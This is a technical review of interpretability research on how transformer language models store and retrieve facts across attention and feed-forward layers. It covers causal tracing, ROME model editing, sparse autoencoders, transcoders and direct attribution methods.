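Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how the model gets from the subject to the answer. They studied about 1,200 prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they describe three stages:

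1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the stream at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, here ownership, to the last position.
3. Upper attention layers use that information to extract the right attribute, "Apple", from the subject's vector.

To test the first stage, Geva and colleagues decoded the stream at the last subject token into its 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, from about 4% for the average of the subject's embeddings in GPT-2. Setting the feed-forward outputs at this position to zero in ten consecutive early layers reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced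 it by less than 30%.

Part of the 88% may reflect general damage to the model. In another test, the attention layers received the bare embeddings of the words outside the subject. They extracted the answer in only 5% of cases, compared with 59% when they received the vectors those words had after the first layer. The first layer evidently does something the model needs for all words, not just for recalling facts, and removing the early feed-forward outputs removes some of that.

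To study the second and third stages, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to selected earlier positions, over a window of several layers. The probability of the answer fell by up to 60% when they blocked attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers, and by 35–45% when they blocked attention to the other words in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

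They also decoded the outputs that each layer added at the last position. In 68.2% of prompts, the top word of at least one attention output matched the model's answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. In the subject's stream, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention doesn't just copy an answer that was already ranked first. However, the answer could have been in the subject's stream along a direction that the unembedding matrix expresses weakly, and an attention head would then only need to map it to a direction that the matrix expresses more strongly.

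Some attention heads seem not only to translate but also to link names to facts in their weights. Geva and colleagues passed the embeddings of the subject's tokens through the heads' value and output matrices and checked whether the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. For at least one head, it was in 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. By a rough estimate, random rankings would give about 2%, assuming 25 heads per layer and four tokens per subject. The test only approximates what a head does on a real prompt, where it normally reads the enriched stream and not bare embeddings. The concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues studied mostly passed on content from the stream, but that finding doesn't extend to every head.

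### Does a successful edit reveal where a fact was?

If a fact is stored in a feed-forward layer, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues built an editing method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the output matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer as a table of keys and values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of unit activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over several texts that end with the subject. To find the value $v_*$, ROME searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, when it replaces the layer's output there. It then changes the matrix to

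$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how activations vary together over Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the factor $C^{-1}$ keeps changes for other keys small. A key here is a pattern across all the layer's units, whereas in the earlier reading each unit had its own key.

After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases on one standard test set. A feed-forward layer can therefore hold a fact in a form that the rest of the model will use. The old fact may have been stored elsewhere, though, since ROME searches for whatever vector produces the new answer.

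Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one through the feed-forward layers, and edited it at nine different layers. To measure success, they compared the probability $p$ of the new answer before the edit with its probability $p'$ afterwards:

$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

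An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.98 scores about 0.98. Edits did not score higher at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, the correlation should be positive. Editing within layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target, also changed many facts whose strongest tracing effects were outside that range.

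Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see what predicted the score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These numbers are less decisive than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at the last layer. ROME changes the layer's output at the subject, and after the last layer there is no attention layer left to carry that change to the end of the prompt.

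Hase and colleagues got a similar result with three other editing methods and with four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, so the finding doesn't depend only on ROME's high scores. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task closely resembled tracing itself, with noise on the subject and the original answer as the target.

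This refutes the assumption that causal tracing shows which layer to edit. It also undermines the claim that a successful edit confirms a fact was stored at the edited layer, since edits succeed at many layers. It doesn't refute the tracing results. Hase and colleagues still accept that feed-forward layers play an important role at the last subject token, and that editing there works better on average than editing at other tokens. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information during a run, not where an intervention can best change it. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

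Both results can be true because the residual stream adds up what the layers write. Suppose layers 5 to 9 each write a vector of length 1 towards "Seattle", and an attention head later reads their total, which is 5. Tracing the original model would find nothing at layers 3 and 12. But an edit that makes either layer write a vector of length 8 towards "Paris" would change the answer, provided the head reads the stream after that layer. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact, which also suggests that the best layer to edit need not be the one that held the old fact.

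### Several layers for one fact

The idea that several layers contribute to one fact has since gained more direct support. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that the subject has to pass through in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Take the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German":

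1. They found the earliest layer after which the vectors for "Angela Merkel" could stay frozen without changing the answer. In their illustration, this was layer 9.
2. They fed the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" directly into a later layer. The layers they skipped received vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so they could only pass on information about the wrong person. They looked for the largest jump that still gave "German". Jumping to layer 5 failed, but jumping to layer 4 worked.
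3. They took the output of layer 4 and again looked for the largest possible jump, which led to layer 8. They repeated this until the subject needed no more processing.

If the two layers add $u^4$ and $u^8$, the subject's vector in this example is $x^0 + u^4 + u^8$. For most facts, the path contained more than one layer and skipped others in between. When Hochman and colleagues allowed the path to end later, they usually found at least one deeper and longer path that also gave the right answer.

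They suggest that this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. If an answer needs several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, whether or not that step holds the fact. This explanation is plausible, but the method shows what a model can do under unusual conditions. Layer 4 never receives bare embeddings in a normal run, so the model may not normally use a path that works in the experiment. Each step also includes both the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer, so the experiment can't separate their contributions.

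Redundancy also occurs where the answer emerges. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found, on a small set of facts, that several mechanisms each contribute to the right answer, and that no single one is enough to produce it but together they are. Removing one could therefore make the answer wrong, even though that mechanism supplied only part of it.

### Different results for Qwen

Most of the early evidence came from GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models from several families, using 100 facts that the models recalled correctly. In GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward outputs had large effects at the last subject token, as expected. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, early attention outputs had larger effects than early feed-forward outputs. Choe and colleagues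 conclude that the Qwen-based models store facts in early attention layers.

Their other tests only partly support this. When they restored the stream but held the attention outputs at their noisy values, the effect hardly fell, so recovering the answer from the restored stream didn't depend on attention. They argue that this test doesn't suppress attention enough. They then set attention outputs to zero over five consecutive layers, and the results again suggested that attention matters more in Qwen.

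Another explanation doesn't require attention to store facts. Early attention layers gather the parts of a name at its last token. "Needle" alone doesn't identify the Space Needle, so a feed-forward layer can look up the landmark only after attention has brought in "Space". Restoring a clean attention output in a noisy run returns the missing part of the name, and later feed-forward layers can then find the fact. The probability of the answer would therefore rise even if no attention weight contained the fact. Zeroing the attention output would also hurt recall, because it would remove part of the name.

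*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a smaller difference. It compares language models that write from left to right with models that fill in masked words. In all four models tested, the main early effect at the last subject token came from feed-forward layers. Qwen and Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights, also showed a smaller effect from early attention. Both studies therefore find an early role for attention in Qwen, but this one does not find that attention dominates the feed-forward layers.

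### Facts in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can also trace the contribution of each expert. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, did this for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, and Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. They added noise to the subject and restored outputs at the last position of the prompt. They measured recovery by the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. For each model, they picked the layer and expert using 128 facts and tested them on 128 others.

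| Model and layer | Recovery from the whole layer | Recovery from the chosen expert | Chosen expert minus the average of other active experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, layer 44 | 0.901 | 0.463 | +0.400 |
| Mixtral, layer 19 | 0.457 | 0.099 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the layer's recovery. Inserting the output it had produced for a different fact didn't help (−0.032), so its output was specific to the fact. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one, but the pair selected by the router did better than random pairs by 0.303. A layer that helps recall a fact therefore doesn't necessarily contain one expert responsible for it.

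This still doesn't show that the Qwen3 expert stores these facts, and Lu and colleagues don't claim that it does. They required the expert to be active on at least half of the facts used for selection, so it isn't reserved for one fact. Restoring it never made the right answer the model's top prediction. Most importantly, they intervened at the end of the prompt in layer 44 of 48. By then, attention may already have brought the answer there from the subject's position, and the expert may only strengthen it.

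Other work suggests that experts may specialise in types of facts. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) shows mathematically how mixture-of-expert models can store keys and values in small groups of experts, with one group for each task. It cites evidence that experts in an earlier Qwen model specialise in relations such as country and capital.

### How roles change during training

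Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied how a model comes to recall facts in the first place. They used 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads, and its final version. Their test set had 160 facts from ten relations, such as a country's capital or a film's director. For each token, they traced the prediction backwards through the model and kept only the components whose contributions exceeded a threshold. They then assigned each component the broadest role that fitted it:

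- general, if it contributed to tokens throughout the sentences
- entity, if it contributed mainly to names and answers
- relation-answer, if it contributed to the answers of a particular relation
- fact-answer, if it contributed only to the answers of particular facts

The model learned location facts faster than people's names. It reached 80% accuracy on location facts by the fifth snapshot, after about 104 billion training tokens. When the answer was a person's name, it reached 80% at the fourteenth snapshot, after about 293 billion tokens.

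The number of active attention heads grew from 113 to 423 over training. Among them, general heads increased from 94 to 233, and heads specific to particular facts increased from 11 to 99. General heads kept their role from one snapshot to the next 95% of the time, but fact-specific heads did so only 48% of the time, and 29% became inactive. The fact-specific heads in the last snapshot and those in the final model had an overlap of only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. This exaggerates the turnover, because the snapshots end at 838 billion tokens and the final model trained on more than 2.5 trillion.

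Feed-forward layers looked much more stable than attention heads. All 32 contributed to the answers, and most were general throughout. Many shifted to relation-answer roles when accuracy passed 80%, around the seventh or eighth snapshot, but layers that specialised usually became general again. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers may provide a stable base while attention heads adapt.

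However, Hakimi and colleagues did not compare heads and feed-forward layers evenly. They assigned a role to a head if it contributed more than 10% of the time, but required 90% for a feed-forward layer. They also treated each feed-forward layer, which contains thousands of units, as a single component. If one unit responds to Canada and another to Nigeria, the layer contributes in both cases and looks general, even though neither unit is. They lacked the computing resources to track individual units, so they can't rule out that units within a stable layer gain and lose particular facts during training.

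## What do sparse feature dictionaries find at each place?

Feature dictionaries are trained without labels, whereas a linear probe can only test for a concept that the researcher has chosen and labelled in advance. A dictionary splits each internal vector into a few directions, called features, that recur across many texts, and the researcher then works out what each feature stands for. Researchers have trained dictionaries on the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs of the same models. The features differ between the three places, but they are hard to compare because the training method suits some kinds of vector better than others.

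### Training a sparse autoencoder

The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an internal vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_u f_u\, d_u$$

Each feature $u$ has a fixed direction $d_u$ of length 1, and its activation $f_u$ sets how much of that direction goes into the rebuilt vector. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero and makes none negative. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens, to minimise

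$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert f \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert f \rVert_0$, or L0, is the number of active features. An SAE has many more features than the vector has dimensions, so without the penalty it could rebuild every vector by using a large number of them at once, and no single feature would need to mean anything. The penalty reflects a hypothesis called superposition: models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, but only a few are present at any one token.

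Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a feature contributes a vector of length 3 that no other feature covers. Leaving it out adds 9 to the squared error, while including it adds 1 to the sparsity penalty, so training favours keeping it. If the contribution had length 0.8, leaving it out would add only 0.64 to the error, so training would favour dropping it. A dictionary can therefore miss a concept that contributes little to the vector's length, even if a probe can decode it and the model uses it.

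Early SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead of their number, which shrinks every activation. With the same penalty weight, the best activation for the contribution of length 3 would be 2.5. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by keeping the $k$ largest activations for each vector and setting the rest to zero.

The size of the dictionary also affects which features it finds. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B. The larger dictionary for the middle of the residual stream has a feature for Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller one is a general feature for historical movements.

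A dictionary trained on the residual stream describes everything that the embedding and all earlier layers have written at a token, so a given feature could come from any of them. A dictionary trained on one layer's attention or feed-forward output describes only what that layer adds. Feature activations can't be negative, so a dictionary needs one feature for adding a direction and another for subtracting it. An unfamiliar feature in a layer's output may therefore be the negative of a familiar one in the stream.

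The lengths of the vectors also vary by orders of magnitude between layers and places, so training with the same $\lambda$ would drop far more from short vectors than from long ones. Lieberum and colleagues therefore rescale the vectors at each place to the same average squared length before training.

### What a transcoder models

An SAE trained on a feed-forward output describes the result of a computation, but not what produced it. A transcoder reads the feed-forward layer's input and predicts its output:

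$$\hat{m} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_u \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}\, N(\tilde{x}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)_u d_u$$

Training minimises $\lVert m - \hat{m} \rVert^2$ plus a sparsity penalty. Each feature therefore links a pattern in the stream to a vector that the layer adds when the pattern occurs. The layer's own units do the same, but hundreds of them can be active at once.

In the earlier example, a layer detects whether two stream coordinates, $a$ and $b$, are equal (both +1 or both −1). An SAE trained on the output needs only one feature, for "equal". A transcoder needs two features with the same output direction, one for "both +1" and one for "both −1", because no single weighted sum with a threshold separates both cases from the unequal ones. The transcoder's features therefore show which inputs make the layer write "equal", while the SAE's feature shows only that the output contains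 it.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, also trained skip transcoders, which add a matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ that maps the input straight to the output. At the same sparsity, these predicted the outputs more accurately. McDougall and colleagues argue that the matrix captures the linear part of the layer and leaves the features to describe what is new. But the matrix isn't sparse, and it can hide part of an explanation. In the example above, the layer's output is

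$$|a+b| = 2\max(0,\, a+b) - (a+b)$$

so a skip transcoder needs only one feature, for "both +1", and the matrix handles the rest. A researcher who looked only at the features would miss that the layer also responds when both coordinates are −1.

Researchers build attribution graphs from transcoders because the direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one's input is linear when the attention weights and normalisation factors are held fixed. But a transcoder only imitates the layer, and it can predict the right output on ordinary text through steps that differ from the layer's own.

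### Dividing an attention feature among heads

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the stacked head values of a layer, before the output matrix. They expected the same features as in the attention output itself, since the output matrix is a linear map, but the stacked values keep the heads apart. A feature's direction $d_u$ then consists of one slice $d_{u,k}$ for each head $k$, and the head's share of the feature is

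$$h_{u,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{u,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{u,j} \rVert}$$

If two heads have slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 and all the others are zero, their shares are 57% and 43%. The shares come from the dictionary's weights, so they are the same for every text. They are based on the slices' lengths before the output matrix is applied. That matrix can stretch one head's slice and shrink another's, so a head's share of a feature may differ from its share of what reaches the residual stream.

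For a particular text, Kissane and colleagues split the feature's activation instead. Before $\sigma$, and leaving out the constant, the activation is a sum of one term per head:

$$w_u \cdot z = \sum_k w_{u,k} \cdot z_k$$

Here $w_u$ is the feature's row of the encoder matrix, and $z_k$ is head $k$'s weighted average of value vectors. Each $z_k$ is a sum over earlier tokens, so the same calculation also shows which tokens the information came from.

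Kissane and colleagues tested the SAEs by replacing the model's vectors with the rebuilt ones. With $L$ for the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ for its loss with the rebuilt vectors and $L_{\text{zero}}$ for its loss with the vectors set to zero, the loss recovered is

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L}$$

They also inspected 30 random features per layer and judged how many they could interpret.

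| Model and layer | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 Small, layers 1–11 | 8–21 | 76–90% | 60–97% |
| GELU-2L (a two-layer model), layer 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma 2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

With only 30 features per layer, a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 92%, so many of the differences between layers could be due to chance.

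Three families of features appeared in every model. Some track the topic of the text, such as pets, and some track the immediate context, such as being inside a question. The third family is induction features, which predict that a particular token will come next because it followed the current token earlier in the text. There are hundreds of these, including one for "board". Kissane and colleagues knew of no induction features in dictionaries trained on feed-forward layers, and suggested that they are unique to attention. That would fit the architecture, since only attention can copy information from earlier tokens, but a feed-forward layer could still respond to a signal that an induction head has already written.

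They also examined the ten features with the largest share in each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so about 90% of the heads seem to perform at least two unrelated tasks. This count depends on one person's judgement of which features are related, but they checked one head, 10.2, without the dictionary. Its top features concerned copying digits and completing web addresses. Ablating this head raised the loss on test texts for each task more than ablating any other head in its layer.

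The dictionary also helped explain how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary" in the sentence about John and Mary at the store. Earlier work had found that attention heads write some signal about position at the second "John", but had not identified what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues zeroed the layer's features one at a time and found three that mattered. All three responded to repeated names that had appeared earlier next to "and", which suggested that the signal records whether the name came before or after that word.

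They tested this without the SAE. At the second "John", they replaced the attention outputs of two layers with outputs from other prompts. These prompts had different names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The replacement preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name, measured relative to zeroing the outputs. Outputs from prompts that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43%.

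### Three suites compared

Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 each cover all three kinds of vector in every layer, using a single training method. Gemma Scope 2 does this for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The papers report how well the SAEs rebuild the vectors and how much the model's loss rises when the rebuilt vectors replace the originals.

| Suite | Attention SAEs trained on | Error in rebuilding the vector | Rise in the model's loss |
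|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Head values, before the output matrix | Similar for all three | Highest for the stream |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Head values, before the output matrix | Similar for all three | Highest for the stream |
| Llama Scope | Attention output | Generally lowest for the stream | Generally lowest for the stream |

The Gemma result could arise even if the stream is no harder to describe. Suppose that stream vectors typically lie at a distance of 100 from their average, and one layer's writes at a distance of 10 from theirs. If an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained in each, the typical error is about 45 in the stream and 4.5 in the write. Every later layer reads the stream, so the larger error does more damage. Lieberum and colleagues give essentially this explanation.

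Loss recovered can reverse the ranking because it measures the damage from an SAE relative to the damage from setting the vector to zero. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the stream with the larger SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162. If zeroing the stream there raised the loss by 8, the loss recovered would be 98%. If zeroing an attention output raised the loss by only 0.05 and using its SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.01, the loss recovered would be 80%, although the SAE did far less damage. The 76–90% that Kissane and colleagues report for most layers of GPT-2 Small therefore can't be compared directly with scores for the stream.

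He and colleagues suggest that the stream does better in Llama Scope because several layers contribute to the same feature, so each layer's output contains only a fragment of it, which may look like noise during training. Their measure of explained variance may also contribute to the result. They divide the error by the squared length of the vector, while Lieberum and colleagues divide it by the squared distance from the average vector. On the Llama Scope measure, a large constant part that the SAE can store in $b_{\text{dec}}$ counts as explained variance. But this couldn't account for the lower loss. The suites also differ in their models, their training methods and where they take the attention vectors, and the disagreement is still unresolved.

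Lieberum and colleagues also measured how reconstruction error changes along a text in Gemma 2 9B. For attention SAEs, it rose over roughly the first 100 tokens and then levelled off. For feed-forward SAEs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly. They suggest that attention does more when there is more earlier text to use, while feed-forward layers mostly process local patterns such as short phrases. This fits the architecture, in which attention moves information between tokens and feed-forward layers process each token separately, but the error measures only how hard the vectors are to rebuild, so it doesn't show what they contain.

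### Attention outputs use fewer dimensions

One reason for differences between dictionaries may be the shape of the data. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors of each kind from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated the singular values $s_k$ of each collection, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of 4,096 perpendicular directions, and from them the effective rank:

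$$\text{erank} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Wang and colleagues also kept only the strongest directions and counted how many it took to recover over 99% of the loss caused by zeroing the vector.

| Vector | Effective rank, as a share of dimensions | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Dimensions needed to recover over 99% of the loss |
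|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | about 60% | 74.7% | 39.1% |
| Feed-forward output | about 90% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 100% | 96.9% |

Attention outputs had the lowest effective rank across layers, texts and four model families. The comparison with feed-forward outputs is the most informative, since both are what a single layer adds. "Collapse" is a strong word, though, because 39.1% of the dimensions is about 1,600. The test also uses average loss, so a direction that matters only for a rare concept could seem unnecessary.

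Wang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the output matrix. Let $z$ be the stacked head values and $e$ a direction of length 1 in the stream. The variance of the attention output along $e$ is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(e \cdot W_O z) = \lVert u \rVert^2\, \operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert} \cdot z\right), \qquad u = W_O^{\top} e$$

Attention output can vary little along a direction either because the head values vary little there or because the output matrix shrinks that direction. Wang and colleagues found that the matrix mainly caused the drop in the weakest directions. A likely reason is that the heads overlap, since each of the 32 heads can write into 128 dimensions and together they fill all 4,096 only if no two heads share any.

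Dictionaries trained before and after the output matrix may not have the same features, even if the matrix loses no information. The matrix changes the length of each feature's contribution, and training drops short contributions first.

Low rank also seems to waste features. Wang and colleagues call a feature dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens. Llama Scope had described dead features as rarely an issue in its SAEs, but when Wang and colleagues examined the same SAEs, they found the most dead features in the attention outputs of all layers and the feed-forward outputs of the last two layers, which also had the lowest effective rank. Features start out pointing in random directions, so many may begin mostly outside the directions in which attention outputs vary, and then lose out to features better aligned with those directions.

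To test a remedy, Wang and colleagues started the features within the most active directions. Combined with an optimiser designed for sparse activations, this cut dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million features. The better starting directions weren't enough by themselves at that size. They regard the causal mechanism as unresolved, but their results offer another possible reason why the residual stream did better in Llama Scope, where all SAEs started from random directions and those for attention outputs had fewer working features.

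### Rank within one prompt

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, also measured effective rank and found that the stream itself becomes low-rank in the middle layers. This doesn't contradict the 90% above, because Eliasof measured how the tokens of a single prompt differ from one another. With $\tilde{H}$ for the matrix of the prompt's $T$ stream vectors, one per row, minus their average, and $D$ for the width of the stream, the token covariance map is

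$$C = \frac{1}{D}\, \tilde{H} \tilde{H}^{\top}$$

This matrix has one row and one column for each of the $T$ tokens, so its rank is below $T$ no matter how wide the stream is. Across 14 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, its effective rank fell to a minimum partway through the network and rose again towards the end.

Both results can be true. Suppose the tokens of every prompt differed along only one direction, but each prompt had its own direction. The rank would be 1 within each prompt but could reach the full width of the stream across millions of prompts. The formulas also differ, because Eliasof uses the eigenvalues of $C$, which are proportional to squared singular values. For singular values of 3 and 1, the effective rank is 1.75 by Wang and colleagues' formula and 1.38 by Eliasof's. The token covariance maps don't separate attention outputs from feed-forward outputs, so they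 can't confirm or refute the dimensional collapse.

### Is a stream feature new or inherited?

Layers only add to the stream, so we might expect a feature to stay active once it appears. This is hard to check with a separate SAE for each layer, because researchers have to match features across dictionaries. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on vectors taken from the stream after each layer, mainly in Pythia models. Each vector was a separate training example, so any feature could be active at any layer.

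Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but for a single token a feature was usually active at only one. For example, a feature might be active at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another. Lawson and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over the layers. Averaged over features, the variance across all tokens was 54–88% of the total for all features together, and the variance for a single token was only about 1–10% of that.

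A feature can switch off while its original write is still in the stream, so features that seem to be new at one layer and gone by the next, as most do, may not be. The SAE keeps only 32 features per vector, and the stream vector grows longer with depth, so a write of fixed length can drop out of the 32 strongest. The concept's direction may also have turned, as Henry found for 17 concepts, so that a different feature now represents it. In other cases, a later layer may have removed the write.

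Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to try to correct for changes in feature directions across layers. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern remained. The tuned lens applies the same correction to every token at a given layer, so it would not correct for changes that depend on the text.

McDougall and colleagues instead design the dictionary to account for features that persist across layers. In their weakly causal crosscoders, each feature reads the model at one layer and helps rebuild the vectors at that layer and later ones. A feature that later layers inherit therefore needs only one entry, assigned to the layer where it starts. The crosscoders cover only four layers of each model, so they locate a feature's origin only roughly. Like the multi-layer SAE, they don't show whether attention or a feed-forward layer wrote the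 feature.

### Multitoken transcoders

An SAE trained on attention outputs has the same limitation as one trained on feed-forward outputs: it describes the result, not how the layer produced it. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, describe a transcoder for attention. Their multitoken transcoder computes features at each source token, moves them with the model's own attention weights and writes them at the destination. Its prediction for the attention output at position $i$ is

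$$\hat{a}_i = b + \sum_u d_u \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h c_{u,h}\, \alpha_{ij}^{h} \Big) f_u(x_j)$$

The activation $f_u(x_j)$ shows what is present at token $j$, and $d_u$ is the vector that the feature writes at the destination. The numbers $c_{u,h}$ form the feature's "head loading vector", which sets how much the feature relies on each head. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the activations and a second, usually much smaller, penalty that prevents dead features.

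Jermyn and colleagues trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. They found induction features that relied mainly on known induction heads. Another feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Many features gave the current token a positive weight and the previous token a negative weight. This weighting requires a combination of heads, as in Adhikari's two-head model.

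To test whether features are spread over several heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. For the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features attended to unrelated tokens more often. They regard this as moderate evidence that attention features are spread across heads. The restricted version could not, in principle, have done better, so only the size of the gap is informative, and part of the gap could arise because the restricted version is harder to train. Together with the finding that most heads in GPT-2 Small have several roles, the result suggests that heads and features don't match one to one in either direction.

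They also found signs that attention features span layers. An SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. But a joint dictionary could save features even if the heads in the two layers did unrelated work, because value vectors are linear functions of the stream, and much of what the stream contains at layer 4 is still there at layer 10.

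Jermyn and colleagues prefer multitoken transcoders to SAEs on attention outputs because the transcoders show both where information comes from and where it goes, but the researchers ask readers to treat all of these results as preliminary. Neither method explains why a head attends where it does. A multitoken transcoder takes the model's attention weights as given, so when a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to one of the options, the transcoder can describe what the heads copy from that option but not how they selected it.

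## How can a concept in the residual stream be credited to the components that wrote it?

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, and the stream is a sum of writes, so the score splits exactly into one term per write. This split is called direct attribution. The number of components that seem to matter can change more than a hundredfold depending on how a researcher adds up the terms. A large term doesn't show that the model needs the component that produced it.

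### Splitting a probe's score

Suppose a probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ reads the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Replacing the stream with the sum of writes gives

$$w \cdot x_i^{\ell} + b = b + w \cdot x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\sum_{h} w \cdot a_i^{k,h} + w \cdot m_i^{k}\right)$$

Each dot product is the contribution of one write. To calculate them, a researcher uses hooks to save every write during a single run, then takes the dot product of each with the probe's weights $w$. A feed-forward layer's contribution splits further into units, where a unit with activation $g_u$ and output vector $v_u$ contributes $g_u\,(w \cdot v_u)$.

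The split is exact, but it explains the score of only one particular probe. Suppose head A writes +1 along one direction when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and head B does the same along a second direction. A probe is perfectly accurate whether it reads only the first direction, only the second, or both equally. Head A gets all the credit for the score in the first case, none in the second and half in the third, and no test of accuracy can distinguish the three probes.

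Contributions also need a baseline. A component that adds 2 to the score of every text makes a large contribution but does nothing to separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Subtracting the component's average contribution on texts without the concept corrects for this.

### From a probe to a next-token logit

The logit of a token $t$ splits in the same way. It is the dot product of the token's row of the unembedding matrix, $U_t$, with the normalised final stream. For RMSNorm, with $r$ for the root mean square of the final stream and $c$ for each write in turn, including the embedding,

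$$z_t = U_t \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot x}{r} = \sum_{c} \frac{(\gamma \odot U_t) \cdot c}{r}$$

The vector $(\gamma \odot U_t)/r$ plays the role of the probe's weights. With LayerNorm, one also subtracts each write's own average entry.

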